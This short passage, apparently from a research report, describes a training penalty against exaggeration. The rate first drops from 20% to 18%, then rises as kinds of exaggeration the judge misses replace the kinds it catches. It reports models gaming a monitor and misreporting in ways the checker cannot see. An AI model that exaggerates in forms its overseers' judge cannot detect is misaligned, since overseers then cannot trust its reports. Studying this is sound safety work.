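In the last case, the penalty appears to work in the first round, when exaggeration falls from 20% to 18% as the kinds the judge catches become rarer. Exaggeration then rises again as the kinds the judge misses take their place.
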